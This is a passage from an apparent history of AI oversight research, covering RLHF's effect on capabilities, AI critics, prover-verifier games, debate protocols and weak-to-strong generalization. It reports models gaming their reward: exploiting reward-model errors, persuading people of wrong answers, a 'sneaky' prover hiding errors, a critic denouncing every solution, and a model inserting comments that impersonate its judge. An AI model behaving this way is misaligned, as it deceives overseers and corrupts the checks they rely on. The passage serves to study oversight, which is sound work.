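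ChatGPT came next, and according to MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), it used the same language model as InstructGPT and similar training, with some conversational data added. John Schulman of OpenAI said that its raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially from InstructGPT's, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

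### Skills taught or skills revealed

The clearest evidence about RLHF's effect on ability comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, before and after RLHF on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The small models scored much worse after RLHF, a severe "alignment tax", while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better when answering without worked examples, an "alignment bonus". The people giving feedback had talked mostly to 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favored the larger ones. But *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already found that milder interventions did not harm large models.

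With worked examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same after RLHF as before it. If RLHF had taught them new knowledge or reasoning, they should still have scored higher. More likely, worked examples and RLHF both show a model what kind of answer is wanted, so a model that has one gains little from the other. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming, although the feedback contained no code. Bai and colleagues presume that these models had become better at following instructions.

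They also asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or only focuses a model on some of its existing behavior, a question they considered subtle and perhaps ill-defined. Their suggested test uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's. For much of training, they found that

gain in reward ≈ *k* · √*D*

where *k* is a constant. Doubling the gain in reward therefore means moving four times as far. Picking the best of several answers from the original model produces a similar curve, and that procedure can't add any skill. Bai and colleagues suggest that training may only be focusing the model for as long as the relationship holds. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results with worked examples.

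In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split the human judgments in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Longer training was partly teaching the language model to exploit errors in the reward model it was trained against.

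These results suggest that RLHF mostly elicited abilities that models had already learned from text prediction. It left raw ability nearly unchanged but made the models far more useful. The argument that competitive methods create new capabilities, as reconstructed from Christiano's 2017 post, does not account for this effect. It concerns methods that train systems to do what nobody could train them to do before, but a method can also speed up AI by making existing abilities worth paying for.

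### Christiano's defense

Christiano argued that RLHF had to come before the methods he cared about more. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require a model to learn from judgments that are expensive to collect. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. A working version, he argued, would change their minds and give safety researchers experience in turning ideas into systems.

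He thought RLHF research had done little harm by speeding up AI. He argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be a small part of total progress. He also thought RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' revenue, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. He expected it to become more important, but the more it mattered, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it.

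In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He estimated that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. They cover only his own work, and the effect of RLHF research as a whole would be larger.

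### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka pointed to ChatGPT, which had raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He valued RLHF's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had also made large improvements to the underlying model since GPT-3. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that was easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same reception. Habryka doubted this, because good conversations are hard to write in large numbers and RLHF gives developers finer control, including over the offensive remarks that had ruined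 earlier chatbots.

The published measurements support Habryka's view that imitation was not nearly as good as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers, and people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Askell and colleagues found that learning from ranked preferences performed much better than imitation, and often improved faster as models grew. But more or better examples might have narrowed the gap, and these preferences don't show how many customers would leave if they got the worse answers.

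Christiano's explanation of the sudden success is stronger. OpenAI had sold access to models trained on human ratings for most of 2022 without any comparable excitement. If training on ratings had been enough, the boom should have started earlier. RLHF may have been necessary for ChatGPT to succeed, but the interface and the free public release were new in November.

Christiano also pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The later one used reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the comparisons he had seen suggested a modest improvement. Other commenters noted that the earlier model had been trained to imitate outputs that people rated highly. Human judgment therefore shaped both models, so comparing them gives little evidence of how a chatbot would have done without it.

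Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a better test in February 2023. It became notorious for hostile replies, and Habryka called it economically unviable. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that two earlier models without RLHF, including Google's LaMDA, had not. Habryka agreed this was plausible but remained skeptical.

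Christiano and Habryka disagreed about the $10 billion partly because they were comparing it with different things. Christiano found the figure unreasonable because so many other things, from better chips to Google's decisions, also accounted for the level of investment. Habryka then said he was counting all AI spending in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. That made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree. They still disagreed about how much time that increase represented.

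| Who estimated | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% increase in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasts one year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate is higher because he expected the new money to go more directly toward artificial general intelligence than most AI spending does. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made competition much fiercer. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. All these figures are rough guesses, but they put the two sides' estimates for the effect of ChatGPT's release itself within a factor of about four to eight of each other.

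### Could the work matter if others would have done it?

Habryka recalled earlier conversations in which people defended RLHF research as work that might not otherwise happen, and argued that they couldn't now excuse its effect on capabilities by saying that someone else would have done it. Another commenter argued that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF if others would have done it anyway, and are responsible for the acceleration if others wouldn't have.

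Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and he wanted it early so that researchers could start on the next problem. On the other half of the dilemma, acceleration is a drawback to weigh against the benefits, and it doesn't by itself make the whole project harmful.

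Christiano's answer is consistent, but it requires that early RLHF research gave safety researchers a head start without making products arrive much sooner. Suppose companies would have built RLHF by themselves in 2022, when it became valuable to them. Safety researchers who had it in 2019 would gain three years to study what comes after it, and products would appear no sooner. If companies would instead have taken until 2024, safety researchers would gain five years, but ChatGPT would also arrive more than a year early.

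Even in that case, the value of the head start depends on what researchers do with it. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and decomposition to give interesting results with Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. He considered this the most compelling argument that the work had not had much impact.

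Habryka doubted that companies would have built RLHF in time. He said that when ChatGPT appeared, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind had used human feedback to train GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Google trained LaMDA on human ratings without reinforcement learning, so a company outside this group had seen the value of human judgments and chosen a simpler way to use them.

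Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He expected that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

Habryka also remembered Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that a lack of RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercial products, because otherwise people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. But if companies did overlook something so valuable for two years, there is less reason to believe they would soon have found it.

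However, in another forum thread, a critic of the field called human feedback the oldest idea in reinforcement learning, comparable to training an animal with food, and objected to safety researchers' presenting it as an advance. If that is right, companies probably would not have missed the idea for long. The engineering could have delayed them, though, since OpenAI's team had to build a lot of infrastructure before RLHF worked on large language models.

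### The overhang argument

Christiano also replied that holding RLHF back would gain less time than it seemed to, because it would create an overhang of capability that people had not yet put to use. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate language models for longer and then catch up suddenly, with less time left to prepare. Similarly, he thought it much safer for the first transformative systems to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since nobody could then scale up quickly from a low level of spending.

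The evidence that RLHF mainly elicits existing skills supports this argument. If the skills are already in the model, anyone who later works out how to elicit them gets them all at once. But the argument applies less well to the investment that followed ChatGPT, which paid for larger models with abilities that earlier ones lacked.

In October 2023, Christiano estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if AI slowed by a year at that point, perhaps half to two-thirds of the delay would be lost later, as developers caught up by making easy improvements faster. That leaves a gain of four to six months. By his figures, an overhang offsets at least half the harm of acceleration but not all of it, and he said it wasn't enough to make speeding up AI a good thing.

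He judged the publicity around ChatGPT more favorably than acceleration in general, because it had started governments talking about AI. If ChatGPT had not caused a stir, GPT-4 might have done so a few months later, or else its successor, and each delay would leave less time between the public noticing AI and AI becoming dangerous. He still guessed that the publicity had been harmful on balance. In the footnote he added to his defense of RLHF, he wrote that drawing such attention to AI a week earlier was plausibly positive.

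Whether alignment research can do net harm by speeding up AI also depends on what else people would do with the extra time if AI came later. Christiano pointed out that if delay were useful only for alignment research, giving up that research to gain delay would make no sense. But governments can also use a delay to set up institutions and debate rules, so someone who values this enough could reasonably oppose research like RLHF. Christiano didn't oppose it, because he thought alignment work could significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

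### Evidence that would settle it

The disagreement combines three effects, and the quality of the evidence differs for each. The tests by Bai and colleagues and Schulman's comparison both suggest that RLHF added little raw ability. It made models much more usable, but it is unclear how much of that gain imitation could have produced. A direct test would train two copies of one base model, one on demonstrations and the other on comparisons, with the same number of contractor hours spent on each. Members of the public, including some trying to make the models misbehave, would then use both for several weeks. The share who kept using or paying for each would be more informative than the benchmark scores and brief ratings available in 2023.

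The effect on investment is the hardest to settle, because the surge happened only once. Internal documents could help. ChatGPT deserves less credit if Google and Microsoft had already planned to increase spending before November 2022, and RLHF deserves more if OpenAI had rejected a version without it as too embarrassing to release. The best evidence about who else would have developed RLHF would be a similar project at a company with no ties to OpenAI's safety researchers, begun before ChatGPT made the method's value obvious, since a later project could have been copying it.

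From late 2024, developers made large gains in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning that used automatic checks. These gains did not depend on human preferences, which suggests that RLHF was never the main limit on raw ability. But work on RLHF had already shown how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and some of that experience probably carried over. Estimates based on ChatGPT's effect on investment leave this contribution out.

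### Progress on RLHF and progress on alignment

Christiano wanted each RLHF project to come with an argument that it would help with an important failure. This is a stricter standard than asking whether a model has become more helpful, which InstructGPT's customers could judge for themselves. He did not claim that all RLHF work was good, and he rejected "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'".

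Some critics feared that RLHF would hide failures by training models not to do anything that looks bad. Christiano replied that without RLHF, people would hide the same failures with cruder fixes, and that RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. Wen and colleagues produced such examples in 2024, when they used RLHF to train models that became better at convincing people of wrong answers. Later research on AI models that critique other models' outputs also built on RLHF, as Christiano had hoped.

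Others thought safety researchers should leave RLHF to the companies, which would need it for their products anyway, and study the problems it wouldn't solve. Christiano's own list of promising work is close to this view. It includes getting models to report what they appear to know but don't say, and training them to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the answer and no other feedback is available. The second would by definition be an advance, so it could add more raw capability than RLHF did.

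Christiano acknowledged that such work would keep making AI more useful and would face the same objections. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described getting AI to do what people want as one item in the "basket" of things that make the technology work. Alignment therefore also contributes to harms other than an AI takeover, for example by letting an authoritarian ruler use AI to replace the many people whose cooperation the state now needs. He thought anyone worried enough to remove something from the basket should start with other items, such as computing power.

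## 2020 to 2026: critics, provers and debaters trained to help a weaker judge

RLHF depends on a judge who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once RLHF worked on language models, researchers began training models to help that judge by criticizing answers, writing answers that are easier to check, or arguing with each other. Their stated aim was better oversight, but if this help makes the judge more accurate, a model trained on the judge's verdicts may also perform better. Most experiments before 2026 measured only the judge's accuracy.

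### Critics that find what people miss

An AI critic reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI's language models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Other people then looked for flaws in new summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Those who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time.

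Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw, to test whether readers helped by a model's critiques were simply accepting bogus complaints. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. About the same share of their complaints was valid either way.

The model could also use critiques to rewrite its summaries, but only the larger versions produced better summaries this way. But Saunders and colleagues thought critiques might not be worth the computation, because generating several rewrites without a critique and keeping the best one seemed to work better. They did not train the summarizer on the readers' improved judgments.

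Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the same model could detect that an answer was flawed and how well it could tell a person what the flaw was. Larger models were better at both, but there was no clear sign that their ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect flawed answers. A model could therefore rate a heat-pump report as probably wrong and still write a critique that missed the error. Closing this gap would be a form of elicitation.

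In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the programs, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings by RLHF. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could tell a critique that caught it from one that only sounded thorough.

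Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs containing ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer did so 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

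McAleese and colleagues write that scalable oversight, unlike research on self-correction, does not seek to "improve the capability of the base model". But they also describe its ultimate goal as training "better and safer policies" (models). Their training also made the critic, CriticGPT, better at finding bugs. They roughly estimate that matching its bug detection without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining computation. They note that attackers could also use strong bug detection, but did not think CriticGPT was good enough for this to matter.

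The obvious next experiment would have been to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare their programs. McAleese and colleagues found this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They recognized that this could fail if the critic repeatedly makes the same mistake, because the ratings would then have a new bias that the model could learn to exploit. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, since experimenters in 2026 could get useful critiques by prompting general-purpose models.

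### The price of an answer that can be checked

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed the answers instead of adding comments to them. They first trained a large model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

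To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large "prover" against a small "verifier", which typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers. Its examples come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a random instruction to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role calls for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.

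In the version that worked best, a solution earned −1 if the verifier scored it below the average for its question. If it scored above the average, it earned the difference when it fit the prover's role and lost that amount when it didn't. The next round restarted from the original models, but the verifier trained on the latest tricks.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". On this measure the method is not competitive, because a developer who wanted only right answers would do better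 without the verifier.

Part of the loss may come from having one network play both the helpful and the sneaky roles, since training in the sneaky role may have harmed its performance in the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a model could reason in any form and then write a separate, readable proof. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read.

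The tax also depends on a comparison with a model trained on known answers. On a hard-to-verify task, no model could be trained that way, so a readable but imperfect model might be the best available. But the published method couldn't produce that model either, because it needs the same known answers to train its verifier. Later projects used similar verifiers to raise performance on hard-to-verify tasks.

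### Debates in words

By 2024, language models were good enough to hold real debates. That year, Akbir Khan and colleagues had them debate the answers to multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Both human and AI judges answered more accurately after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer whether or not it is right.

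Hiding the story from the judge creates an artificial need for help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Judges did clearly better with debate than with no help when they couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when they could see everything. Some of the earlier benefit therefore seems to have come from finding the right passage, which is a weaker skill than exposing an error in reasoning.

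Neither team trained its debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using a small model and, again, stories hidden from the judge. The model debated copies of itself and learned to prefer speeches that made a GPT-4 judge more confident in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its own quotations.

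To find out where the advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose scores are averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

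Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points, which leaves at most two for replies. Irving and colleagues had expected most of the benefit to come from refutation. The experiment also did not measure the quality of the debaters' own answers, because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) updated these results with newer models and no hidden information. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. In three of five pairings of strong models and weaker judges, the critic raised the judge's score, an average of how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at spotting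 wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat its opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Removing the replies again made no measurable difference. Commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiment, one LessWrong reader objected that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. The objection is fair because the critic was free to agree. The result means that developers could get most of the benefit from one extra critique, which takes much less compute than a full debate.

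### When the honest side can't find the lie

The theoretical case for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can always trace Alice's false total to a single number, however long the search takes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated under realistic limits, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might also limit iterated amplification.

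Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob runs a fast test and learns that the number isn't prime, so at least one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false. To say which one, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right and lose the debate. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so questioning her doesn't help.

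The same could happen with a savings estimate that rests on hundreds of plausible assumptions. The honest side may be sure the estimate is wrong but need far more computation to show why than the liar needed to invent it. Honesty would then be uncompetitive, and training would select against it.

In **Doubly-efficient debate** (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time and a liar gains nothing from using exponentially more. In the simplest case, Alice calculates the council's heating costs in a spreadsheet of 1,000 lines and shows every line. Bob repeats the calculation and finds that line 612 doesn't follow from the lines above it. The judge checks only line 612. Bob does about as much work as he would to calculate the answer himself, and Alice can't reach a false total without a false line, however much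 computing power she has.

However, Alice has to write the whole calculation in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to break the short reasoning into smaller claims and explore only part of the long version, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

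**Prover-estimator debate** lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the error is. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that part.

For the 600-digit number, Bob could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. He then expects one of the thousand claims to be false, which matches his test result, without having to find it. Alice can't exploit his uncertainty because she can't find the false claim either. If she picks a range with no factor, Bob's estimate is off by only a thousandth. If she repeats the trick inside that range, his error is at most a millionth.

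This protection limits the guarantee for honest debaters to arguments whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. An honest proof that needs a thousand separate steps to hold may not qualify, because Bob's small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the whole. The honest side is therefore guaranteed a computationally feasible strategy for only some true claims.

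We can learn little from the one attempt to train this protocol. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and neither side learned to play the game. The prover often split claims into unrelated ones, and training barely changed its behavior. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning, but models this weak might have failed at any game of this kind.

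### Training on the debate's verdict

Researchers did not directly test whether debate improves the judged model until 2026. They used tasks with known answers, kept those answers out of training, and used them afterward to measure the effect.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to play both a proposer, which solves competition mathematics problems, and a critic, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. The proposer ended up more accurate than with consultancy but less accurate than when the known answers were used as the reward. The judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to denounce every solution in emphatic language, sometimes after first agreeing with it.

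The proposer can improve while its judge deteriorates because its reward depends on how each attempt compares with its other attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects most solutions but rejects good ones slightly less often, the proposer still learns to write good ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because the main plots come from a single training run, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

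A larger experiment at Google DeepMind found that debate can protect both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge answered about 67% of the problems correctly.

| Source of the reward | Model's best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
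|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge after reading a critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers. The gain of two points is small, and the statistics somewhat overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. The more important difference came afterward, when the model trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and the judge's own checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than the two points suggest.

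The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, which the judge favored. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for winning.

Researchers have some disagreement about whether the critic has to be trained. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques brought no significant further gain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better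 than the judge alone. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty samples optimizes against the judge much less than a long training run does, and a fixed critic may be enough until the model learns to get around it.

Training with these debates does not yet match the alternatives. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps than with the judge alone, because half of each batch trained the critic and they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. Their model was also worse than one trained on known answers, so a developer who had those answers would not choose debate to improve a model's math.

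It is also unclear how much of the model's ability came from debate training and how much it already had. The model performed slightly worse than the judge at first and overtook it after a little training, which suggests that it had unused ability. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with known answers, it learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and conveying it.

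Debate could be an advance on tasks without an answer key, such as research or policy advice, but the evidence doesn't cover those tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion when there is no final answer to check. Researchers could test this using schools that switched to heat pumps years ago. They would train two models to forecast the costs, one through debate and one from the judge alone, and use the actual bills only to compare the forecasts.

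## 2023 to 2025: weak-to-strong generalization as alignment test and as elicitation of latent capability

Researchers train critics and debaters to improve the judge's verdicts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead left the judge weak and studied what a stronger model would learn from its flawed labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they found that the stronger model often outperforms the weak one that supervised it, much as a pupil who works out what a teacher is trying to teach can outdo the teacher, even if the teacher marks some exercises wrongly. They named this effect weak-to-strong generalization.

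Burns and colleagues worried about models whose work nobody can check, such as a million lines of complicated code. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user wanted. The supervisor would then only need to "elicit what the strong model already knows" rather than teach it.

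### Three training runs and one score

Each experiment takes three training runs:

1. Researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to half of the questions. It then labels the other half, making some mistakes.
2. They train a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They train the same large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the model could do the task if the labels contained no errors.

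The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results for openly available models. A supervisor based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, judged answers to science questions correctly 64.7% of the time. A much larger student trained on its labels reached 77.9%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 46%.

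A PGR of 0% means the student did as well as its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. On a set of reading questions, a student trained with one method scored 62.2% and its supervisor scored 64.9%, for a PGR of −11%.

A higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a more skilled student. When Lang and colleagues used a better supervisor for the science questions, the student's accuracy rose to 88.1%, but its PGR fell to 45% because the performance gap had also shrunk.

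Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Setting | PGR when the student simply trains on the weak labels | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | About half for GPT-4 with a supervisor at GPT-2's level | Confidence loss, nearly 80% |
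| Finding the best move in a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Bootstrapping, which helped large students most |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Generative finetuning, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last row matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

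### Letting the student disagree

Simple training on weak labels pushes the student to copy all of them, including the wrong ones. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers.

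The confidence loss gives some weight to the student's own opinion. For each statement, the student trains toward a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives the statement "a heat pump can deliver more heat than the electricity it uses" a 30% chance of being true, and the student gives it 90%. Training on the supervisor's labels alone would pull the student toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so the student mostly keeps its correct answer. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student can learn the task from the labels before its own answers count for much.

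With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues had balanced the data so that about half the statements were true, and they set the rounding threshold to match. The method is also practical only for questions with few possible answers. In Lang and colleagues' tests, it helped on the science questions, but on the reading questions the student did worse than its supervisor.

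Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The supervisor labels chess puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on up to the largest. As in iterated amplification, each improved model helps train the next. This worked for chess, where students had learned well from supervisors close to their own size, but it helped little on the language questions and not at all with reward modeling.

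Generative finetuning first trains the strong model to predict the text of the conversations it will later have to judge, including good and bad answers but not the labels showing which ones people preferred. This is meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, so that training on weak labels can pick them out. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues had to calculate PGR against a higher ceiling. A developer with perfect labels and no interest in weak supervision would therefore have a reason to use it.

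Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far a student can outdo its supervisor:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement between the two)

Here C is a constant. A student can improve a lot on its supervisor only if it disagrees with it a lot, but training on the weak labels reduces disagreement. If training cuts the disagreement to a quarter, the largest possible improvement halves. Disagreement makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it, since the same proof is consistent with the student being worse than its supervisor by an equal amount. Yao and colleagues derive a similar limit for calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will be overconfident too.

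### Where the analogy is too kind

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that human supervisors may be easy for future models to copy, because those models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors. GPT-4 had no similar training on the errors of small models, and larger students copied fewer of those errors than smaller students did.

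Burns and colleagues tested the effect of copying by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, which made its errors trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 20% to almost zero with simple training, and from around 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The encouraging results on language questions therefore depended heavily on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

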